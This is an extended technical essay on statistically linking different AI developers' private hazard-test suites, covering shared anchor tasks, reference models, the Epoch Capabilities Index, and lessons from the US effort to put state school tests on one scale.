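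Calibration and projection are not available either. Calibration requires common tasks or a reason to think the two sets of models are equivalent, and projection requires models that have been tested on both suites.

Statistical moderation is possible but misleading. Suppose each developer has tested five of its own models and both sets average 40%. Aligning the distributions would assume that the two developers' models are equally capable on average, when an official is trying to find out whether they are. Equal scores could hide a real difference in ability, as with models X and Y.

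An analyst could try to link the private suites by pairing models with similar scores on public benchmarks, but this can give the wrong answer about which suite is harder. Moses describes links of this type, which match test-takers on weaker information when they lack a suitable common test. The resulting scale applies to hypothetical groups defined by that information. If one developer had removed dangerous biology from its training data, its model could match a rival on general benchmarks and still know less about weapons. The analyst would see the model's low score on its developer's private suite and wrongly conclude that the suite was harder.

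For suites that developers have written independently, this leaves social moderation. Judges could agree on a standard, such as being able to guide a novice through a laboratory procedure, and decide what performance on each suite meets it. They would need to see the tasks or detailed descriptions of them. They might conclude that both models meet the standard, or that only one does, but they could not say that 73% on one suite equals 60% on the other.

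Developers could do better, even without sharing any tasks or models, if they built their suites together, as the designers of the Army Alpha did. Suppose a trusted body held a large pool of tasks and gave each developer a different random selection of 100. If the difficulty of the tasks in the pool had a standard deviation of one logit, the average difficulty of the two suites would typically differ by about 0.14 logits, compared with the one-logit gap between suites A and B. The developers would still have to run the tasks under the same conditions, and the pool would have to cover the skills that matter to both.

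## The US attempt to put state school tests on one scale

American states choose their school tests independently, much as AI developers choose their hazard tests. In the late 1990s Congress asked whether statistics could make the states' results comparable. President Clinton had proposed Voluntary National Tests in fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics to show parents how their children compared with a national standard. Opponents suggested that linking existing tests might give parents the same information.

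In November 1997 Congress asked the National Research Council whether one scale could relate existing state and commercial tests to each other and to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). The council's committee gave a mostly negative answer in *Uncommon Measures* (1999).

NAEP is a federal survey of what US students know. For each state, subject and grade, it typically tests about 1,750 students in 100 schools, according to Reardon, Ho and Min (2026). Each student answers only a few short blocks of questions, and different students get different blocks. Pooling the answers gives good state and national averages across a wide range of material, but no student answers enough questions for a reliable individual score.

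### What could make a link misleading

The committee reviewed earlier research and compared the tests states were using. It counted a link as feasible only if readers could draw valid conclusions from the linked scores and the work needed to build it was manageable.

Differences in content were one threat to validity. One state's eighth-grade mathematics test might concentrate on multiplication and division, and another's on patterns and early algebra. Even test-makers who agree on what to cover may differ on details. NAEP and TIMSS, an international mathematics test, had very similar frameworks, but only NAEP included questions that students were meant to answer with a calculator.

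Question format matters too. The committee's interim findings, which the National Academies published in June 1998, cite a study of NAEP's 1991 state mathematics results. When researchers scored the multiple-choice and short-answer questions separately, the states ranked differently on the two formats.

Small changes in how a test is run can also add up. NAEP changed several details of its reading assessment in 1984, and the 1986 results showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. According to the National Research Council, follow-up studies found several very small effects, none of which could have produced those results alone. Differences between two developers' test procedures could likewise distort a comparison of their results, even if each difference seems trivial.

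The committee also considered the tests' margins of error, the consequences attached to scores, and changes in the tests over time. A difference in any of these didn't automatically rule out a link, but it meant some uses of the linked scores might be unsound.

The number of links was a practical problem, because fifteen tests form 105 pairs and each pair would need its own data, analysis and checks. California had tried to let school districts choose their own tests and compare the results, but publishers and others submitted more than 40 tests. Many people also feared that districts would pick the test that best matched their curriculum, because schools could earn money for high scores. The state abandoned the plan and chose a single test.

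### What the committee concluded

The committee found that it was not feasible to put the full range of state and commercial tests on a single scale. It also found that it was not feasible to report individual students' scores from all those tests on the NAEP scale or as NAEP achievement levels (basic, proficient and advanced).

The National Research Council then considered smaller sets of tests. It said that linking two tests may be possible under limited conditions, but that some uses of the link may be defensible and others not. Reducing the number of tests doesn't help much unless those left are very similar. Linking most existing tests to NAEP would be problematic for individual students' scores, and the links would probably be unstable unless the other test closely resembled NAEP in content, format and use.

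The committee took no position on whether the country should have national tests, and it left policymakers to decide how much error they could tolerate. It also thought that a longer version of NAEP might allow better links. If students answered six blocks of questions instead of two or three, researchers could estimate each student's NAEP score reasonably well and compare it with the same student's score on another test. The few similar attempts had produced limited and mixed results.

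### How earlier links had performed

The committee's review covered links of very different quality:

| Tests linked | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight commercial reading tests, 1972–73 | 21 groups of about 5,000 students each took two tests | Reasonably accurate for individual scores |
| California Achievement Test and NAEP, four states | Matched score distributions in each state | The same score became 254, 260, 268 or 274 on NAEP, depending on the state |
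| Stanford Achievement Test and NAEP, two states | Matched distributions separately for boys and girls | The same low score differed by about 10 NAEP points |
| Four state mathematics tests and NAEP, 1996 | Predicted each student's NAEP score | 95% intervals more than 70 points wide |
| Iowa Tests of Basic Skills and NAEP | Set matching achievement levels by judgement and by statistics | At the advanced level, the tests classified at least two-thirds of students differently |
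| NAEP and TIMSS, eighth-grade mathematics | Matched US distributions, then checked the link in Minnesota | Predicted that 6% of students would reach the international top tenth; 7% did |

The reading project, called the Anchor Test Study, shows how much money and testing a good link can require. It had a $1 million contract, and another 200,000 students took part in setting national norms. The eight tests made up almost 90% of the reading tests states were giving, but some had changed by the time the results came out, so the conversion tables were already obsolete.

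The link from the California Achievement Test is perhaps the clearest warning, because all four states used versions of the same commercial test, which its publisher had already put on one scale. The link still varied by 20 NAEP points between states. That is about 0.6 standard deviations, since NAEP scores within a grade have a standard deviation of about 30 to 35 points. The study could not determine whether the test versions, the content, the students or their motivation caused the spread.

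Motivation was also a problem in a study of 8,239 applicants to the US armed forces, who took both the military entrance test and a NAEP survey. The statistical link between the tests was precise to about 0.02 standard deviations, but it placed recruits much lower on the NAEP scale than their military test results implied. The researchers suspected that the applicants had made little effort on NAEP, which they knew would not affect them. Checks on the precision of a link can therefore miss a large error that affects nearly everyone who took one of the tests.

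### Rising scores in Kentucky

Even a good link between two tests can become inaccurate when schools have a reason to raise scores on only one of them. Education Week (1998) reported that results on Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, could bring teachers bonuses worth millions of dollars statewide or expose schools to sanctions. NAEP results had no such consequences for schools.

The committee cited evidence that scores in Kentucky and North Carolina had risen "somewhat more" on the state tests than on NAEP. It attributed the difference to teachers gradually fitting their lessons to the state test, which made that test easier for each new group of students while NAEP stayed about as hard.

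Suppose a state score of 60 matches a NAEP score of 250 when the conversion table is made. Four years later, the state average has risen from 60 to a score that the table converts to 260, but students' actual NAEP average is 253. The table now overstates their NAEP performance by seven points. Testing more students in the first year would not have prevented this error.

Kentucky's students may still have learned something. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* tried to determine how much of the large KIRIS gains was real improvement and how much was inflation. On NAEP, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading average rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a statistically significant gain. However, Lauress Wise notes that the share of students excluded from the average grew from 3.9% to 8.9% over the same years. If the additional 5% would have scored 40 points below the rest, excluding them would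 account for about two points of the 5.9-point gain.

### Why averages are easier to link than individual scores

The TIMSS link in Minnesota worked fairly well partly because it compared groups of students. In the 1996 study of four state tests, the error in a single student's predicted NAEP score had a standard deviation of about 20 points. If those errors were independent, the error in the average for 400 students would have a standard deviation of 20 / √400, or one point.

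However, averaging doesn't remove an error that all the students share. If a district's lessons suit the state test so well that every student's predicted NAEP score is five points too high, the district's average will also be five points too high, no matter how many students it has. The committee warned about this type of bias, and wrote in its summary of the Anchor Test Study that combining students' results into school or district averages would have increased the error.

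Reardon, Kalogrides and Ho (2018), in *Validation methods for aggregate-level test scale linking*, linked average scores from different tests and checked how well the link worked. They wanted to compare school districts across the country, even though each state had its own test. NAEP provided average scores for every state but only a few large urban districts.

They began with the number of students in each of a state test's proficiency categories. From these counts they estimated how far each district's average was above or below the state average, in standard deviations. They then used the state's NAEP results to convert this distance to the NAEP scale:

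district's NAEP average = M + S × d / √r

M and S are the state's mean and standard deviation on NAEP, d is the district's distance from the state average on the state test, in standard deviations, and r is that test's reliability. Dividing by √r corrects for chance errors in students' scores, which make districts look closer together than they are. For example, in a state with a NAEP mean of 240 and a standard deviation of 35, a district 0.3 standard deviations above average on a state test with a reliability of 0.9 gets 240 + 35 × 0.3 / 0.95, or about 251.

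The formula assumes that districts would compare with each other in the same way if their students took NAEP instead of the state test. Reardon and colleagues checked this assumption against the actual NAEP averages of the urban districts (17 in 2009 and 20 in both 2011 and 2013), which they had not used to build the link. After correction for sampling error, the linked and actual averages had a correlation of 0.95. They typically differed by about four points. The linked averages were 1.8 points too high on average, and the errors were similar in size for boys, girls and the larger racial and ethnic groups.

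Some of the largest errors were for Atlanta in 2009, when there was systematic cheating on the state test. These errors shrank after the cheating was exposed. The link had converted inflated state scores into inflated scores on the NAEP scale, and only an outside test could reveal the problem.

The study ran a wider check using MAP, a test that several thousand districts had chosen to give. The districts' positions within their own states correlated with their MAP averages at 0.87, and linking them to NAEP raised the correlation to 0.93.

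Reardon and colleagues also tested whether the link captured differences between grades. In the urban districts, the linked and actual differences between fourth and eighth grade correlated at 0.85 in reading and 0.98 in mathematics. Changes from year to year varied too little between districts for a useful check.

NAEP tested only fourth and eighth grades, every two years, so the researchers filled in the other grades and years by drawing straight lines between the known results. To check the missing years, they hid the 2011 state results, estimated them from 2009 and 2013, and found almost the same error as before. They could not check the missing grades this way. *The SEDA measures of district educational opportunities via a common assessment* (2019), published by NWEA, the organisation behind MAP, found that the linked data showed steady growth from third to eighth grade, while growth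 on MAP levelled off by the end of elementary school.

Reardon and colleagues concluded that their estimates suit research on broad national patterns but should not be used to rank districts in different states whose averages are close. If two linked averages each have an independent error of about four points, the gap between them has an error of about 5.7 points. A three-point gap is therefore weak evidence that one district is ahead.

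Other researchers disagreed about how much the checks had established. Bolt (*Commentary on Reardon, Kalogrides, and Ho's "Validation Methods"*, 2021) saw preliminary support for using the link in research. Davison (*Commentary on "Validation Methods for Aggregate-Level Test Scale Linking"*, 2021) suggested that the error might depend on a district's performance and that the data might support the method only over a limited range. Moses and Dorans (*Aggregate-Level Test-Scale Linking*, 2021) pointed out that the method combines tests that measure different things and that states give under different conditions and use in different ways.

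### What is different when the test-taker is a model

Many of the practical obstacles in schools come from the students. The National Research Council notes that a student who takes two tests may be tired by the second or may have learned something from the first. If the tests are months apart, the student may also have changed. A tester can instead run a fresh copy of the same AI model on each suite. Students can't be retested as they were years earlier, but a developer that keeps an old model can run it on suites written years later.

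Retesting also makes large comparisons more manageable. Running one model on fifteen suites, more full tests than any student could sit under good conditions, would provide a comparison for all 105 pairs of suites. The main obstacle for private hazard tests is getting permission to run the model on every suite.

Repeated runs reduce chance error, but they can't remove differences in content between tests. In the 1996 study of four state tests, the standard deviation of NAEP's own measurement error was usually 9 or 10 points, while that of the error from the link was 16 to 20. Without the measurement error, the 95% interval for a student would still have been about 63 to 78 points wide, down from about 71 to 86. More testing on the state side might also have helped, but a student who was good at algebra and poor at geometry would still have done better on one test than the other. Models' skills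 can be just as uneven, and question format also affects their scores, as with the two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test.

Refusals can make a model look less able than it is, as low effort may have done for the military applicants. A tester may be able to run a version of the model that refuses less.

Linking averages would be less useful for AI models than for school districts. An analyst could treat each developer as a state and its models as districts, but this would require a common test with results for every developer's models. Most developers also have too few recent models to estimate their average and spread reliably. Officials usually need a result for one model, not an average for its developer.

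Kentucky schools wanted high scores, but a developer may prefer a low hazard score that lets it release a model with fewer safeguards. Suppose it removes from its training data the topics that its own suite covers, but leaves in related dangerous material. The next model's score on that suite would fall, while its score on another developer's suite might hardly change. A link based on the older model would then understate the new model's score on the other suite.

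## Shared anchor tasks inside different test suites

Two developers can keep most of their tasks private and still link their results if both suites contain a few of the same tasks. Psychometricians call these tasks anchors. Test publishers use them when different groups take different editions of an exam. *A Comparison of Four Linear Equating Methods* (2013), a research report from ACT, explains that anchors let publishers separate the difficulty of an edition from the ability of the group that took it.

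### How four anchors link two suites

The analyst first chooses anchor tasks that cover the same skills as the two suites and range from easy to hard. Each developer then runs its model on its own suite and on the anchor tasks, with the same tools and budget for both.

Next, the analyst estimates difficulties separately for each suite. The zero point of each scale can be the average difficulty of that suite's private tasks. Models X and Y from the first example both scored 73% on their own suites, so each has an ability of 1 on its own scale. An anchor's difficulty is the model's ability minus the logarithm of the model's odds of solving it. If Y solves an anchor in 71% of many attempts, that logarithm is 0.9, and the anchor's difficulty on B's scale is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

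The two scales differ by the average gap between the anchors' difficulties:

k = (1/m) Σ [b(i, A) − b(i, B)]

Here m is the number of anchors, and b(i, A) and b(i, B) are the difficulties of anchor i on the two scales. Adding k to any ability or difficulty on B's scale converts it to A's scale. The table shows the calculation with four anchors, before and after the third anchor leaks into Y's training data.

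| Anchor | Difficulty on A's scale | Difficulty on B's scale | Gap | B's scale after the leak | Gap after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.3 | 0.8 | −1.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.9 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.0 | −0.75 | 1.5 |

Without the leak, k is 1.0 and Y's estimated ability on A's scale is 2, which is correct. After the leak, Y solves the third anchor 95% of the time, so that anchor looks two logits easier. This raises k to 1.5 and Y's estimated ability to 2.5. One leaked task therefore makes the link overstate Y's odds of success on every task in suite A by about 65%.

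The analyst should therefore check each anchor for drift, meaning a change in its difficulty relative to the other anchors. The third anchor's gap of 2.9 is far from the others, and dropping it brings k back to 1.03. Michaelides, a psychometrician, has studied a simple graphical version of this check, the delta-plot, which compares each question's difficulty in two groups. In *A review of the effects on IRT item parameter estimates* (2010), he lists wording, position, exposure and differences in teaching among the causes of drift, and treats keeping or dropping an anchor as a matter of judgement. An unusual gap may be due to a leak, but Y may also be better at that skill. The check also assumes that most anchors are sound, because if three of the four had leaked, the sound one would look like the outlier.

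Finally, the analyst estimates the linking error, which is roughly the standard deviation of the gaps divided by √m. In the example it is 0.09 logits before the leak and 0.47 after. More attempts at each task would make each gap more precise, but some anchors would still suit one model better than the other, and only more anchors can average that out.

The formula assumes that a logit is the same size on both scales. If the anchors' difficulties are more spread out on one scale, the analyst must also multiply by the ratio of the spreads.

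When each suite has been run on only one model, an official who wants to know whether X or Y is more capable is in effect relying on a test made up of just the four anchor tasks. Before the leak, Y's average log-odds on the anchors are 1.25 and X's are 0.25, which gives the one-logit difference without any results from the private tasks. The private tasks are still useful, because the link shows how hard each suite is, which helps place later models that are run on only one suite.

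### How many anchors and models a link needs

A common rule is to use 20 anchors or 20% of the test, whichever is more. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) cites this rule and an experiment in which 10 to 30 anchors worked well alongside 45 unshared questions, but five did not.

They then simulated 400 situations, 1,000 times each, in which anchors linked three tests. The correlation between the true and estimated difficulties averaged 0.42 with 25 test-takers, 0.82 with 100 and 0.97 with 500. The correlation was 0.88 when guessing was impossible and 0.76 when a guess had a one in four chance of being right, so anchors with open-ended answers should work better than multiple-choice ones.

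A developer is unlikely to have 100 models of its own to test, but a model can attempt the same task many times. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, used only nine models, with 40 attempts at each task, to set the difficulties of tasks on behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. To keep the statistics simple, they gave every task the same discrimination. They then held the difficulties fixed and estimated only the ability of each new model.

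This works if the new model's ability is within the range of the original nine. Wang and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee this for future models, so their method also creates tasks near a new model's level and runs the nine models on them to estimate their difficulty. Those estimates may be imprecise if the new model is much stronger than the rest. If the best of the nine has an ability three logits below a new task's difficulty, it will solve the task about twice in 40 attempts. Developers of the most advanced models would often face this problem, because they want to measure models more capable than any before.

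### Adding benchmarks without changing the old scale

Task sets change over time, so a link between today's suites may not help with next year's. An analyst could recalculate every difficulty whenever a new suite arrives, but this would take more and more work and would shift the abilities already estimated for older models. An alternative from psychometrics, fixed parameter calibration, keeps the anchors' difficulty and discrimination at their original values and estimates those parameters only for the new tasks.

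*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to AI benchmarks. The researchers took a version of IRT in which a model has several abilities rather than one, and fitted it to an initial dataset using a group of reference models. They then sorted the questions into clusters with similar statistical properties and kept the most representative question from each cluster as an anchor. When they added a dataset, they estimated the properties of its questions while holding those of the old anchors fixed, then chose new anchors from it. A new model had to answer only the accumulated anchors, and the researchers used its answers to predict its score on the full dataset.

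They tested this on two collections of public benchmarks. One had results for 395 models on six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, including questions on science, mathematics and common sense. The other had results for 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge test. The datasets already existed, so the researchers added them in random order to imitate a growing collection.

With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were typically within 2 to 3 percentage points of the full scores. The error stayed low as the collection grew, and was close to the error from recalculating everything at each step. The predicted and actual model rankings correlated at 0.94 on the Leaderboard and 0.98 on MMLU.

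The MMLU figure is weaker evidence for the statistical method than it appears. A hundred anchors from each of 57 subjects make up about 40% of the questions, including every question in the smallest subjects, and averaging a model's score on 100 random questions per subject also gave a correlation of 0.98. The method helped more on the Leaderboard, where fixed calibration gave correlations of 0.94 with 100 questions per dataset and 0.88 with 25, compared with 0.91 and 0.82 for random questions.

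Errors were much larger when the researchers chose the questions with the highest discrimination instead of one from each cluster, because those questions covered only a narrow part of the range. However, Weber and colleagues found that high discrimination improved some measures of a link's quality, so it may be best to look for discriminating anchors at every level of difficulty.

Habba and colleagues conclude that the method needs at least dozens of reference models. On the Leaderboard, predictions were unstable with 25 and became reliable at about 100, while 25 were enough on MMLU. Researchers can meet this requirement on public benchmarks because hundreds of models are openly available, but a private weapons test may have results for only a few models from one company.

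*Growing Pains* also differs from hazard testing in that it took its anchors from the same datasets whose scores it predicted, so every test model had answered a sample of each dataset. If two developers shared a block of anchors from outside their own suites, neither developer's model would have answered any of the other's private tasks. The study's good predictions don't show that such a block would represent those private tasks.

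Treating the anchors' difficulties as fixed also means that any later change in them will distort the scale. TIMSS, the international mathematics and science study, treats its repeated questions as equally hard from one round to the next. *Investigating the Impact of Item Parameter Drift for Item Response Theory Models* (Park, Lee and Xing, 2016) examined 21 of these questions from 1999, 2003 and 2007 and found evidence of two hidden groups among the students, which conflicts with the assumption that each question has one difficulty for everyone. An AI anchor task that leaks in 2026 would make later models look better than they are and would affect the estimated difficulty of every task set added afterwards.

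### National questions in state tests

After the National Research Council found that the states' existing tests could not share a scale, policymakers asked whether states could add a few national questions to their own tests. Achieve, an independent policy organisation, had started to develop a way to do this but gave up after considering the difficulties. Congress asked for a second study, and the National Research Council's resulting report, *Embedding Questions* (1999), considered whether questions from NAEP (the federal survey) or another national test could give each student a score comparable across states.

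The committee examined three designs:

| Design | What students take | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Double duty | A full national test and separate state questions, with some national questions counting towards both scores | Covers only states that give the same national test |
| NAEP blocks | The state test and three fixed blocks of NAEP questions | Individual scores are imprecise, and the blocks don't represent all of NAEP |
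| Item bank | A state test that includes national questions chosen by the state | States can choose questions that suit their students |

The NAEP blocks would add 45 to 75 minutes of testing per subject and still give imprecise individual scores. The chapter *Three Designs for Embedding* estimates that with 95% intervals of 70 points, like those in earlier predictions of NAEP scores, about 70% of students would be placed at the right achievement level, 14% too low and 16% too high.

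An item bank would be even less suitable. A national study could estimate each question's difficulty in advance, but those estimates would no longer hold once states chose their own questions and teachers concentrated on them. Even without cheating, scores would probably rise if states chose questions that matched the local curriculum.

A question's difficulty can also depend on the test around it. According to the chapter *Environment for Embedding*, a question tends to be harder at the end of a long test than at the end of a short one, and a question about a poem may be easier in a test with other poetry questions. Researchers had found that these context effects could be large, but they could not predict their size in a particular case. The committee also estimated that giving the test three months earlier or later could change a state's average NAEP reading score by up to 16 points, enough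 to move it 26 places in the state rankings.

A short extract may also leave out something important. In Iowa, eighth-grade mathematics scores were roughly stable in the 1990s if the total excluded a computation test, but fell steadily after 1991 if the total included that test. An extract without computation questions would have missed the decline.

The committee concluded that embedding would not give valid and comparable national scores for individual students while the tests or testing conditions differed substantially. It made no recommendations for improving the plan because some obstacles, such as differences in motivation and security, might be impossible to remove. It also warned that embedding was often complex and could expose secure questions. The National Research Council was more positive about the double-duty design, which more than 20 states already used, because students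 take the whole national test under standard conditions.

A trial in Georgia illustrates the difficulty. The state placed 17 NAEP mathematics questions in its 1992 state test. About 40,000 students answered the first nine, and another 40,000 answered the last eight. *Raising the Stakes of Test Administration* (Kiplinger and Linn, 1993) compared their results with those of Georgia students who had answered the same questions in NAEP two years earlier.

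Students in 1992 did better on the first nine questions, by 0.18 standard deviations, but slightly worse on the last eight, by a statistically insignificant 0.04. If an analyst had used one half of these questions as anchors, the apparent change in students' ability would have depended on which half they chose. The share of correct answers on each question had a correlation of 0.97 between the two tests. This means that the harder questions on one test were largely the harder ones on the other, but the correlation could have been this high even if every question in one half had become easier by a similar amount. Kiplinger and Linn could not tell whether the differences in performance came from the questions' difficulty, their place in the state test, two or three extra months of teaching, or a real change in achievement.

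### Secret anchors held by a third party

For hazard tests, an outside body could hold the anchor tasks and keep them secret. Each developer's model would attempt them along with the developer's own suite, and the outside body would calculate the link between the suites. Developers would not have to show each other their private tasks, but the outside body would need the results for each task and enough information to judge whether the anchors suited each suite.

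AISI could hold the anchor tasks, since it already has private hacking tasks and works within government, but a foreign developer might not want to depend on it. SecureBio has the expertise for biological anchors, although developers are its clients. The Frontier Model Forum could coordinate the work, but its members are the companies whose models the anchors would compare.

The holder should choose which anchors each developer uses, because a developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards could benefit from picking hard ones. If its model does badly on the anchors, its private suite looks easier by comparison, so a given score on that suite indicates less ability.

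Refusals can have the same effect without any bad intent. Suppose model Y refuses in half of its attempts at each of the four anchors but never refuses its developer's own tasks, perhaps because the anchors use more alarming words. The link would then put Y about 0.8 logits below X, although Y is really one logit above X. The holder would therefore need to record refusals.

If the gaps between anchors' difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the linking error is 0.25 logits with four anchors, 0.11 with 20 and 0.05 with 100. Twenty anchors would be enough to detect a one-logit difference between two models, but not a 0.1-logit difference. They would also be a large addition to a 33-question test like the one in Anthropic's Claude 4 report. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which would not be true if a developer's training data covered the whole topic and made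 all the anchors easier.

A developer can easily recognise the anchor tasks in its suite because it wrote all the others, so keeping them secret depends on who runs the test. Even if the organisation that holds the anchors sends them to the model over the internet, the anchors pass through the developer's servers and may remain in its logs. If the developer later trains on those logs, the next model will have seen the anchors. The holder could require the developer to delete the logs, or it could run the model on its own computers, which would require a copy of the model.

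More testing increases this risk, but it also makes the estimate of an anchor's difficulty more precise. If a model solves an anchor 71% of the time, the chance error in the anchor's difficulty is about 0.7 logits after ten attempts and about 0.2 after 100. The extra 90 attempts leave 90 more records that could leak. The holder could limit the damage by replacing some anchors each year while keeping enough old ones to connect the new set to the scale.

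Different pairs of suites could also have different anchors. Suites A and B could share one block and suites B and C another, so that A and C are linked through B. Weber and colleagues note that such chains are less vulnerable to leaks than a single block used everywhere. However, linking suites indirectly increases the error. If each link has an independent error of 0.11 logits, the error between A and C is about 0.16 logits.

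A task's position in the suite should matter less for models than for students if each task starts in a fresh session, because nothing carries over from earlier tasks. Differences in tools and computing budgets are a bigger problem. Suppose Y's developer gives it a large computing budget on suite B, but the holder gives it a small one on the anchors, which lowers its performance there by one logit. Suite B would then look one logit easier than it is, and later models that took only suite B, with the large budget, would get ability estimates one logit too low.

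If the anchors instead run with each developer's own tools and budget, the link between the suites is sounder, but the comparison is between whole systems, not just models, so one model may look stronger only because its developer gave it more tokens. The holder could run the anchors both ways, using the developer's settings to link the suites and a common budget to compare the models. This would double the runs and leave more records.

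**Information hazards.** The anchor tasks that most resemble dangerous ones may contain dangerous details, and every organisation that receives them could leak them. Some may also be classified, so a government could not legally share them with a foreign company. Safer substitutes, such as troubleshooting a harmless laboratory procedure, are easier to share, but a model could do well on them and still lack the specialised knowledge that a private suite tests.

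**The anchors may not represent the suites.** Suppose Y is one logit better than X at virology but no better at chemistry. If all the anchors concern virology, the link will put Y one logit ahead, and an official might wrongly apply that result to chemical weapons. The holder could use a separate block of anchors for each skill and report one link per skill. At 20 anchors per block, five skills would require 100 tasks.

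At that size, the anchors would amount to a test of their own, and the double-duty design might be better. The holder would run one full set of tasks on every model under the same conditions, and each developer could count the relevant results towards its own suite's score. The models could then be compared directly on the common set, and developers could still use private tasks for threats it doesn't cover.

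## Reference models as the link in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers can also link two suites by running the same model on both, rather than by putting the same tasks in both as the anchor method does. The shared model is called a reference model.

In the earlier example, model X scored 73% on suite A and model Y scored 73% on suite B. Suppose both developers also test a reference model, R, which scores 50% on suite A and 27% on suite B. These scores correspond to 0 and −1 logits, so B is one logit harder than A. Y did as well on the harder suite as X did on the easier one, so Y is one logit more able. The general formula is:

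θ(Y) − θ(X) = [L(Y, B) − L(R, B)] − [L(X, A) − L(R, A)]

L is the logarithm of a model's odds of success on a suite. In the example, the result is [1 − (−1)] − [1 − 0] = 1. Each bracket compares two models on the same suite, so the suites' difficulties cancel, but the chance errors in all four scores remain.

With this method, the developers don't have to show each other any tasks. But the calculation assumes that the gap between R's two scores comes from the suites and not from R's own strengths. Suppose A tests coding and B tests image understanding, and the two are equally hard for most models. If R is half a logit better at coding than its general ability suggests and half a logit worse at images, B will look one logit harder than A. Using more reference models reduces this error, unless they all have the same strengths.

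Psychometricians call this common-person linking. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* because fitting an IRT model to thousands of questions at once would have taken too much computing. They divided each of five benchmarks into groups of at least 100 questions and estimated the difficulties in each group separately. They then aligned the groups' scales using the more than 3,000 models that had answered every question. Hazard tests, like most pairs of public benchmarks, have far fewer models in common.

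### How the Index combines benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked public benchmarks even though most models had taken only some of them. The authors work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and at Google DeepMind, which funded the study. Epoch uses the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new scores come in. The formula is:

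score = σ(α(C − D))

This is the IRT formula applied to a model's average score on a benchmark instead of its chance of success on a single task. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they vary widely, the average score rises gradually with capability, so the slope is shallow.

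Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the Index. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points on the Index to go from a score of 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13. A ten-point difference between two models therefore corresponds to a difference of 0.8 logits on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI.

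The original study covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, with at least four scores for every model. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which use consistent procedures, and others came from outside sources whose procedures varied.

To fit the formula, the researchers started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard program then adjusted these values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. This took a few seconds. The program did not use models' release dates or the amount of computing used to train them.

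Any model with scores on two benchmarks helps to link them, so no single model has to serve as R. In Epoch AI's published data, for example, GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, which contains competition problems. The stronger o3-mini scored 77% on OTIS Mock AIME and 11% on FrontierMath, which is harder still. OTIS Mock AIME therefore links GSM8K to FrontierMath, even though a model that does moderately well on either of those two would score close to 0% or 100% on the other.

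As with models X and Y, the scores alone determine neither the scale's zero point nor the size of its unit. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The Index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

Index value = 130 + 20 × (C − C(Sonnet)) / (C(GPT-5) − C(Sonnet))

A model whose capability is halfway between the two fixed models gets 140. The current version of the Index uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for every model except the two fixed ones. Each range describes a model's position relative to those two.

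Epoch AI's *Overview* says the Index uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says seven newly added benchmarks also feed into it, which would make 48 if Epoch has removed none. Each update recalculates the whole scale, so a model's value can shift slightly even if its own scores haven't changed, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A developer that wrote an Index value into its safety policy would need to specify the version.

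### How well one scale predicts scores

Ho and colleagues first compared the formula's predictions with the scores they had used to fit it. The predictions explained 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40.

They also hid a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. For a score near 73%, this is roughly half a logit, a large error when the gap between X and Y is one logit. The error in a model's estimated capability is smaller if the model has taken many benchmarks, because its strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks partly cancel out.

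When the researchers randomly dropped some of the benchmarks, the estimated rate of progress at the frontier was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. They also compared benchmarks that leading developers had used to publicise their models with those they had not. Models' capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This somewhat eases the concern that developers train their models for particular tests, although the comparison used only 19 recent benchmarks.

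The checks don't show that equal steps on the Index are equal steps in capability. Epoch says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on an online forum, objects that these intervals come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. The study's own results support the objection. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, it predicted hidden scores about equally well. So the data can't be used to tell which shape is right, and the two shapes would space the models differently.

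The scale is least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most scores are on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. Tests of the most dangerous capabilities may have the same problem.

### What average scores and a single number leave out

Ho and colleagues used average scores because results for each task were not available for many benchmarks. As a result, a benchmark's weight depends on how its results are divided. If a tester splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and enters both, it counts roughly twice, although the split adds no new evidence. A developer that reported a virology test as four separate scores could make virology count four times as much as a chemistry test with one score.

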